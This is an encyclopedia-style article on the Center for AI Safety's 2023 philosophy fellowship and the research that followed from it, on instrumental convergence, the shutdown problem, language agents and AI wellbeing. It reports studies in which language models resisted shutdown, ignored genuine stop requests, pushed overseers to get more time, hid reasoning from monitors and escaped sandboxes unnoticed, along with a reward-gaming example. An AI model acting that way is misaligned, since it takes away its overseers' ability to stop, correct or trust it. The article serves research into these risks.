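# The Center for AI Safety Philosophy Fellowship and Its Research

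## How the fellowship was set up and who took part, 2022–2023

The Center for AI Safety Philosophy Fellowship brought about a dozen academic philosophers to San Francisco from January to August 2023 to work on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. The organisers wanted conceptual research, which clarifies ideas and tests arguments rather than building or measuring AI systems. Much of the research concerned existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

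### The host and its reasons

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit founded by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, hosted the fellowship. On its *About Us* page, CAIS describes its work as research and field-building, which means bringing more people, money and institutions into a research area. CAIS then had fourteen employees and collaborators, who did experimental safety research and ran an online course, competitions and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Hendrycks had already worked on projects close to philosophy, which trained language models to answer ethics questions and game-playing agents to behave ethically.

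CAIS said it wanted philosophers because the concepts of AI safety, like those of most young fields, were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and philosophers have more practice than most people with such concepts. It credited three philosophers, Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers, with already having helped to develop the field.

The organisers set out a three-step model for this work on the program's page, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. A fellow first finds a place where the existing literature is unclear, next breaks the problem down using conceptual analysis and the relevant philosophy, and then publishes the result to inform technical and policy strategy. One of their example questions was "Could advanced AI systems pose an existential risk, and if so, how?"

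One example is *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft by the fellow J. Dmitri Gallow. It examines part of Bostrom's 2014 argument that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. That part is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. It is unclear what counts as "many different goals", or how strongly those goals must favour the shared means to justify worry. Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to work out what follows if an agent's basic desires are picked at random. The answer affects how seriously to take Bostrom's conclusion, and therefore where researchers should put their effort.

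CAIS was vaguer about the last step. It wrote that better frameworks would let researchers and "key decision-makers" reassess their strategies, but named no laboratory or policy body that planned to use the papers. Its second aim, which was easier to act on, was to encourage academic philosophers other than the fellows to do this kind of research. CAIS's review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), listed the fellowship under field-building and not under CAIS's own conceptual research.

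### The announcement and the terms

Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) presented the program in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 September 2022. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of its users care about AI risk. Two weeks earlier, CAIS had also approached philosophers directly by advertising the position as *Research Fellow* on PhilJobs, the job board that academic philosophers use.

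CAIS advertised a program running from 9 January to 4 August 2023, with some flexibility for individual candidates. Each fellow would receive a $60,000 grant and a $20,000 housing stipend. CAIS would also pay for travel to San Francisco, any student fees, and daily lunch and dinner. It advertised eight vacancies but expected eight to fifteen fellows. The strongest fellows could hope for full-time research work at CAIS afterwards, and CAIS promised to connect the others with other institutions.

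Applicants needed to hold a PhD in philosophy or be studying for one, and CAIS encouraged professors to apply. Applicants did not need experience with AI, because the organisers had planned the introductory training for beginners. They sent a writing sample, a personal statement and any earlier research. CAIS interviewed some candidates remotely and planned to fly those it selected to San Francisco for a weekend visit in November. In September, CAIS extended the application deadline to 7 October to fit the academic job market in philosophy.

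The advertisement grouped possible topics under four headings. Three were about how to build moral decision-making into AI systems, how AI could pose existential risks, and which tensions arise in designing AI systems, such as giving an agent broad goals without also giving it a reason to seek power. The fourth was criticism of the existing literature, including whether the concepts and arguments about existential risk from AI had substantial flaws. Some of the fellows did criticise those arguments, although CAIS itself was not neutral on the subject. In May 2023, while the fellows were in residence, it published the Statement on AI Risk, an open letter warning of extinction from AI.

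One reader of the forum announcement regretted that the program excluded undergraduates, master's students and people with a talent for philosophy but no formal training in it. The organisers replied that they were looking mainly for people at PhD level, but would consider an undergraduate with significant research experience. Another reader asked whether fellows could continue their existing research. The organisers answered that the work was full-time, so fellows would have to do unrelated projects on evenings and weekends, but a fellow whose own research agenda already suited the program could pursue it there.

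A commenter also pointed the organisers to an existing list of problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) to which philosophers might contribute. The commenter most wanted work on metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. The organisers said they would look at the list. No fellow's profile mentions a project on metaphilosophy.

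A PhD student who was unsure about taking seven months off that year asked whether the program would run again. The organisers said this would depend partly on the results of the first round, but they would be excited to repeat it the next year if all went well. The fellowship the Center for AI Safety scheduled for summer 2026 is a different program, which lasts under three months and is meant to help academics turn their research toward AI.

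### The grant

The fellowship's funding came through Open Philanthropy, an organisation that recommends grants, mostly to causes it considers important and neglected. The grant record, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, lists an award of $1,433,000 in February 2023, a month after the program's start date. The grant covered more than the fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy, it also supported prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS in 2022 and a workshop on adversarial robustness, the ability of an AI system to behave properly when given inputs designed to make it fail.

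Neither funder gives a breakdown, but at the advertised stipend of $80,000, twelve fellows would have cost $960,000, about two thirds of the grant. That would have left an estimated $473,000 for the fellows' travel and meals, any staff and speaker costs charged to the grant, the workshop and the prizes. The actual stipends may have been somewhat lower. Laskowski, one of the fellows, values his fellowship at $71,664 in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

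### The fellows

In its review of 2023, CAIS refers to "a dozen academic philosophers". Eleven have profiles on the CAIS website that give their positions at the time and their main projects.

Four of the eleven studied what goals or rules an AI agent might have and how it would then behave. One was Gallow, whose Center for AI Safety profile, *Dmitri Gallow*, lists him as a senior research fellow at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, part of Australian Catholic University. Elliott Thornley, a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, worked on coherence (whether an agent's preferences fit together as decision theory prescribes) and corrigibility (whether an agent lets people correct it or shut it down).

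Mitchell Barrington, a PhD student at the University of Michigan, studied how to train AI agents to have absolute constraints, which are rules they will not break whatever they stand to gain. William D'Alessandro, a postdoctoral fellow at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, studied what could go wrong with a similar idea, AI that follows standard forms of deontology. These moral theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

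Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at Australian Catholic University, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, wrote several papers together. Goldstein was mainly interested in language agents, which are language models placed in a larger program that gives them memory and goals and lets them plan and act. Kirk-Giannini also worked on the safety of these agents, as well as on AI wellbeing and on cooperation and conflict between future AI systems.

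Three more fellows worked on language models themselves:

- Jacqueline Harding, a PhD student at Stanford, brought ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. Harding also wanted to tie talk of future risks to concrete harms in the present.
- Robert Long had recently finished a PhD at New York University while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Long studied whether AI systems could be sentient, and what to make of a language model that reports on its own states.
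- Nicholas Laskowski, whose profile lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, worked on what it would mean for an AI model to be honest, which he distinguished from being truthful. His CV shows that he moved there from California State University, Long Beach, in the year of the fellowship.

The other two had less in common with the rest. Frank Hong, who had a PhD from the University of Southern California and was about to start a postdoctoral position in Hong Kong, wrote about "superbeneficiary" AI, systems that could get far more good out of the same resources than humans can. Many theories of value seem to imply that such systems have a stronger claim to those resources, and Hong wanted to know how human survival could still be justified. Nathaniel Sharadin, an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong, worked on AI regulation, alignment and the ethics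 of AI research, and argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers should not release most AI research to the public.

Other records support much of this list. The University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* and MINT Lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow* both list a fellowship at CAIS in 2023. MINT Lab is a research group on AI and ethics to which Gallow belongs. In a workshop biography, Long (2023) calls himself a current Philosophy Fellow. *Harding CV* gives January to August 2023, which matches the advertised dates. MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski* lists a stay of six months, not seven. The flexible dates may explain his shorter stay and perhaps his smaller stipend.

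That leaves eleven names on the list, not a dozen, so either CAIS rounded up or a twelfth fellow had no profile. Some of the fellows' collaborators could be mistaken for fellows. Pamela Robinson, then a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian National University, wrote a draft for the program with Goldstein, but its introduction does not call her a fellow. Peter Park led a survey of AI deception that Goldstein's profile attributes to Park "and other CAIS staff and affiliates". Hendrycks, who edited a special journal issue on AI safety with Kirk-Giannini, was the director of CAIS.

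Only two of the eleven fellows, Barrington and Harding, were still PhD students. Four were professors, and Gallow was a senior research fellow. At least some of the group were new to AI. Goldstein's university, ACU, reported in 2023 that he began to study the ethics of AI after he came across ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only weeks before the program began. Laskowski's publications before the fellowship are about moral philosophy, gender and sexual orientation, not AI. Long had already worked at an institute known for research on existential risk. Newcomers with secure academic posts were arguably a good choice for a program that aimed to bring new people into the field, because they could go on to teach the subject and supervise students in it.

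### Speakers and midpoint drafts

The advertised program included seminars and reading groups alongside the fellows' own research, and CAIS invited guest speakers. The program page lists thirteen. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, among them Railton, Yale's Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul, Princeton's Lara Buchak, and Hilary Greaves, a former director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The other four were technical researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, and David Krueger of Cambridge. Most of the speakers were therefore not technical researchers, although CAIS wanted philosophy to guide technical work. The fellows presumably had other contact with technical researchers, since CAIS had its own team.

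About halfway through the fellowship, the fellows began posting unfinished papers online to get feedback. They collected them under the title *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss technical work on AI alignment. Gallow's paper appeared there as a draft with a note asking for comments, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted one of their joint papers in the same way. The forum's readers included people who work on AI systems and who could object if a philosopher had misunderstood how such systems are built.

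The timetable was loose. Five drafts on CAIS's news page are dated between 12 May and 14 June 2023, from three to almost eight weeks after the program's actual midpoint in late April. Thornley released a first draft on 20 February, six weeks after the start, but the draft of his main paper on shutdown did not appear until October, after the fellowship had ended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also entered their paper on language agents in an essay contest on the future of AI run by Open Philanthropy, which had recommended the grant for their fellowship.

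## The work on shutdown and power-seeking, from 2023 drafts to 2026 tests

Three of the fellows' drafts dealt with the worry behind the instrumental convergence thesis, that a capable AI agent might gather power or resist shutdown whatever its final goal. Gallow examined the thesis itself, Thornley tried to work out exactly when an agent would interfere with its own off-switch, and Goldstein and Robinson proposed an agent that would want people to shut it down.

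### Random desires and instrumental convergence

Bostrom lists five means that are useful for a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. He infers from their usefulness that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*, the journal article that grew out of the 2023 draft. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail.

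To examine what agents would actually pursue, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. Sia assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, according to how well it satisfies her desires. She then takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Gallow treats her desires as a random draw that meets three conditions:

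- We have no reason to expect any one outcome to satisfy Sia better than any other.
- An outcome is as likely to beat the shared average by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest.

On these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer action A to action B as the reverse, so if her only options are to hoard resources or not, the odds are even. With three or more options, however, some choices become more likely than others. Gallow finds that Sia is biased toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping her current desires, and toward actions that give her more choices later.

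The bias against chance comes from averaging. If an action is certain to produce one outcome, its expected value is the value Sia assigns to that outcome, which could be very high or very low. If an action could lead to four equally likely outcomes, its expected value is the average of four independent values, which varies only half as much. The certain action is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with one in three for each if she were unbiased.

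A "bias" toward a choice means only that Sia is more likely to make it than if every option were equally likely, so the choice may still be improbable. Of the three biases, only the one toward keeping one's desires is on Bostrom's list. The bias toward certainty could even count against survival, since a new and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by surviving. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

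The third condition is the easiest to doubt. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably like a world with a million and one about as much. If real desires follow such patterns, resources could serve many of them at once, and Gallow's model would not capture this. One reader of the draft objected that most random desires would make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would seek power early. Gallow was unsure how the reader's example would turn out, but stood by the narrower result that an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

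Developers also don't pick an AI system's desires at random. Gallow grants that training a system for a task may well make it desire to do that task, but sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on Bostrom's own assumptions. The result therefore shows how little follows from rationality alone, not what a trained system would want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a different formal analysis and reaches a similar conclusion, finding some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but suggesting that it might not help much with prediction.

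Even if AI agents want power, they may not take it from everyone else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that most people want money but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity.

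### The shutdown problem

A power-seeking agent would be less dangerous if people could turn it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) addresses a problem that Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because developers forced to choose between a safe agent and a useful one might choose the useful one.

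Thornley had in mind agents that know about the shutdown button and can interfere with it, for example by copying themselves to new servers. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does not pose this problem because it neither knows that people could shut it down nor has any way to stop them.

Thornley's first theorem concerns a situation with three available actions: leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause the pressing. The actions change only the probability of shutdown. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

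- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead about where each action would lead.
- It does not care, in itself, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It does not mind how probability is divided between prospects it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
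- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Such an agent will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers that, or to cause shutdown if it prefers shutdown.

Suppose that continuing to run is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 2. If the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance of shutdown, and the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If blocking the button cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The agent blocks the button because doing so has the higher expected value, although it has no hostility to people or fear of death.

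Thornley's second theorem shows why making the two outcomes equally valuable rarely works. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Any small improvement to one of two equally good options then breaks the tie. Thornley considers an agent that discovers facts for people and can find from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it will have a reason to hasten or delay its shutdown.

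The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up some value now for more value later will, in some cases, also give up value now to control the shutdown button later. The time and resources that tampering usually takes might therefore not deter such an agent. More patient agents will give up more value for this control, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley wanted the theorems to guide the search for a solution, since a safe agent must violate at least one of their conditions. Thornley doubts that developers who trained an agent to dislike manipulating the button could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough, because they cannot yet explain much of what their systems do. Online readers of the draft objected that nobody wants an agent to hold its chance of shutdown constant in every situation. Thornley agreed, and replied in the discussion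 of *The Shutdown Problem* that the first theorem covers only situations where the agent can influence nothing except that chance.

### Two remedies

Goldstein and Robinson propose reversing an agent's usual preference about shutdown by making shutdown its final goal. Its designers would let it reach that goal only by doing useful work. If it escaped their control, it might turn itself off.

The main objection follows from Thornley's first theorem. If shutdown is worth 10 to an agent and continuing to run is worth 2, the agent gains by raising the chance of shutdown from 50% to 90%, just as the earlier agent gained by blocking it. If it can reach the switch, it will shut itself down and do no work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar design from 2016 as "suicidal" for this reason. If only people can reach the switch, the agent has a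 motive to make them use it, which it could do by behaving dangerously.

Thornley set out his own remedy in 2024 and developed it further afterwards. It gives up complete preferences by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the whole history of what an agent does and what happens around it until it shuts down. A POST agent prefers some histories to others of the same length, but has no preference between histories of different lengths. In practice, having no preference means choosing at random. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference persists when one option is slightly improved, so an extra coin at the end of a long run does not make the agent prefer that run to a short one. The proposal and the experiments described below came after the fellowship and are not part of its output, although Thornley took part in several of the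 experiments.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST and other conditions together imply Neutrality+, a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Roughly, the agent adds up how good each option would be at each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is, and picks the option with the highest total. It behaves as if it could not affect when it shuts down.

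In the earlier example, leaving the button alone has a total of 10 + 2 = 12. Suppose blocking uses resources worth 1 whether or not it succeeds. Its total is then 9 + 1 = 10, so the agent leaves the button alone, even though blocking would raise the ordinary expected value from 6 to 8.2. If blocking used no resources, the totals would tie and the rule would not forbid blocking.

### Training for Neutrality and Usefulness

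Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce POST. The team, which included Thornley, scored agents on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

Usefulness = Σ p(l) × c(l) / m(l)

Both sums are over the possible run lengths l, where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, c(l) is the average value of the coins it collects in runs of that length, and m(l) is the highest average any strategy could achieve at that length. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1, its maximum, when the agent chooses each length half the time, and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 when the agent achieves the highest possible average at every length it chooses.

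The agents moved around grids of up to five by five cells, collecting coins before a time limit. Each grid had a button that gave them more time. Each agent played 32 rounds in the same grid without remembering earlier ones. The reward for a coin of value c was λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m, where λ is a number below 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the longer length in its first two rounds has its third-round reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the longer length again, and by about 1.11 if it chooses the shorter one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary the length by choosing at random.

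The team trained some agents with this reward and others with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, then tested them on 200 grids they had not seen in training. The team used two standard training algorithms. The ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64 on Usefulness, and 0 on Neutrality under both. The agents with the new reward scored 0.74 on Usefulness under both algorithms, and 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the gain in Usefulness and suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting too closely to the training grids.

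The team also used the new reward to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the task. The model chose the best long run in 436 of 1,000 test cases and the best short run in the other 564. The same model trained with the ordinary reward always chose the long run. In a separate test, the models could influence a human overseer to gain more time. The model trained with the ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the one trained with the new reward did so 47% of the time.

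A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the theory better, because the models could delay shutdown only by accepting a lower score at every run length. Training cut the average probability of delaying shutdown in this way from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. These are large reductions, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never make that trade. Llama also overgeneralized from the training, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at each length.

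### Objections to the theorems and to POST

An agent can score high on Usefulness without getting the most done. Suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run at most 3. An agent that chooses each length half the time and always collects the maximum averages 2 coins, while an ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 3. Both score 1 on Usefulness. If the long run offered 99 coins, the averages would be 50 and 99.

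In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls this a high "safety tax". Thorstad compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how the button affects how long it can work. Thorstad argues that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them.

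Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that an agent following Neutrality+ would still work competently, much as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could change when they would die. That is plausible for work that does not depend on keeping the agent running, but the loss in the coin example remains. The team planned to measure everyday usefulness in later experiments.

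Thorstad's other objection is about the theorems' role in arguments for existential risk. Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request would give the agent new information, since people who urgently ask a machine to stop probably have a reason. Suppose that after such a request, the agent in the earlier example expects that continuing to run would end badly, and so values it at 0 instead of 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1 and blocking it is worth 0.2, so the agent does not block it, even though it meets all six of Thornley's conditions.

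A request can also change what the agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes would likewise care whether it obeys or ignores a request. It would therefore not meet Thornley's condition that manipulating the button does not in itself matter to the agent.

Both points depend on the agent caring at least somewhat about what people want, but POST is meant as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals. If an agent cared only about its coins, a request would not make it value them less. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the shutdown argument could assume an agent this indifferent, but says they would need to argue for that assumption. He sees a large gap between an agent that sometimes disobeys and one that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it not to. The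 disagreement is therefore about how badly training could go wrong, which the theorems do not address.

The two approaches may also be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both uncertainty and incomplete preferences. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, a model of a machine helping a person.

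### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of math problems, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

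At that stage, the researchers had not told the models to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to allow the shutdown. Much of the behavior therefore looks like confusion about which instruction mattered more, although Grok 4's results are harder to explain that way.

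A model might also ignore a request to stop because it suspects the request is fake. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, gave models a way to check. The researchers cut short recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for verification that the request came from a trusted operator. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six kinds of request at ten points per task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

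With verification available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without verification, with 300 responses per model on each of the first two sources. In another test, they hid 32 fake requests per model in files and query results, and the right response to these was to keep working.

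| Model | SWE-bench, with verification | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with verification | Terminal-Bench, without | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
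| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

*Percentages show how often each model failed to comply with a genuine request, as measured by Biyani and colleagues.*

Without verification, some models that rarely obeyed fake requests to stop also ignored many genuine ones. Fable 5 stopped for only one fake request, but kept working after 23% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench. Verification did not prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models then said they wanted to finish or submit their work first.

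These results cannot refute Thornley's theorems, which cover only what follows if an agent has certain preferences, but they can show whether current models act like the agents in the theorems. An agent that met the first theorem's conditions and preferred to keep running would block the button every time it could, not in a few percent of cases. But *ShutdownMod* did not put the models in that position, because the shutdown request had already arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown.

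The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues comes closer to the theorems, since the models knew about the shutdown in advance and could interfere with it. In both studies, though, the models were working on assigned tasks. Biyani and colleagues want future tests to use models that pursue goals they chose themselves, or models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals.

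## The work on language agents and AI wellbeing, 2023–2026

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote two papers about language agents while at CAIS. In one, they argue that these agents make AI safer, and in the other, that some may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Both papers rely on the same example, a simulated town called Smallville that Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google built in 2023.

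### How a language agent works

A language model on its own stores nothing between requests, so the surrounding program provides a language agent's memory. Smallville has 25 characters, each with a written backstory covering its occupation, relationships and goals. As a character moves around the town, the program records the character's observations as plain English sentences in a file called the memory stream.

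The file soon becomes too long to use in full, so the program has the model score each memory for importance and pick out the ones that matter in the current situation. It also has the model generalize from the memories, for instance about what the character values, and adds the results to the file. The model then uses the backstory and the most important memories to write a plan for the next day. The character acts on this plan, but the model can revise it if something unexpected happens.

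One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of Smallville, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into the plan. The researchers had not supplied these steps.

### The safety argument

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. They start from estimates that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made in 2021. Assuming that someone builds AGI, and that each earlier item on the list holds, Carlsmith's probabilities are:

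- 40% that it will be much harder to build AGI systems that are unlikely to seek power than to build equally capable ones without this safeguard
- 65% that some systems will encounter inputs that lead them to seek power
- 40% that they will go on to disempower humanity permanently
- 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe

Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents should greatly reduce both of the 40% figures and moderately reduce the 65% figure, making the total risk about ten times smaller. For example, lowering the three figures to 13%, 50% and 16% would reduce the total to about 1%.

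Their reasons concern how developers give an AI system its goals. Developers usually train a system by rewarding it, and it is hard to find a reward that captures exactly what they want. One team wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. In another experiment, an agent learned to collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, as if they were valuable in themselves.

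A language agent's programmer can simply write down the goal. The agent's files can then list apples as the goal and shields as part of a plan for getting them, so the agent is less likely to confuse the two. The agent is also easier to understand, because people can read its goals and plans to find out why it did something, whereas the numbers inside a neural network are very hard to interpret.

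One weakness is that writing the goal in English does not remove habits that the language model reading it acquired in training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that models trained on human approval tend to adapt their answers to what they expect users to think. A commenter on their forum post had a related concern. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had worked on a somewhat similar design, worried about attacks on the underlying model, and proposed resource-intensive solutions. The commenter saw no comparable discussion for language agents.

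The philosopher Yum objected in 2024 that AI systems that reliably do what people want are also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper's claim was only about losing control of AI, not about deliberate misuse. His reply answers the objection to the paper, but it doesn't show whether language agents reduce total risk.

### Reasoning without writing it down

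Developers now widely use language models as agents for long tasks, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can read that reasoning as well as the agent's files. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this as an opportunity for safety, because monitors can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that it could be fragile.

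The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found evidence for that warning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes tests of models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which gives the full results, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

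In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing down any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take those students up to about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words.

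These findings weaken the claim about readable plans more than the claim about written goals. People can still read the goal in an agent's file. But if a model can do that much reasoning between reading the goal and writing the plan, the plan may leave out the reasons the model chose it. The Smallville agents ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model, so their files were probably a better guide to their behavior.

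Another AISI experiment gives some idea of what oversight is like without readable reasoning. Models tried to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, but the model still refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

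AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A tenfold reduction in risk therefore looks optimistic for current agents, unless developers find a way to keep the important reasoning in writing.

### Whether the party planner wants a party

The safety argument works even if the party planner only behaves as though it wants a party. In *AI Wellbeing* (*Asian Journal of Philosophy*, 2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it may really want one. They argue first that language agents have beliefs and desires, then that beings with beliefs and desires can have wellbeing, and finally that such beings can have it without being conscious.

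Philosophers disagree about what beliefs and desires are. Rather than defend one theory, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini work out what the most popular ones imply about the party planner:

- Dispositionalists say that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Given what the planner had recorded about the town, inviting the residents and asking for their ideas was a good way to bring about a party.
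- Interpretationists say that a being has beliefs and desires if its behavior makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. Without the goal of holding a party, it would be hard to explain why the planner had all those conversations.
- Representationalists say that a belief or desire is something inside the agent that has a meaning and helps to cause its behavior. The planner's files contain an English sentence about the party, and the program feeds that sentence to the model that decides what the planner does.

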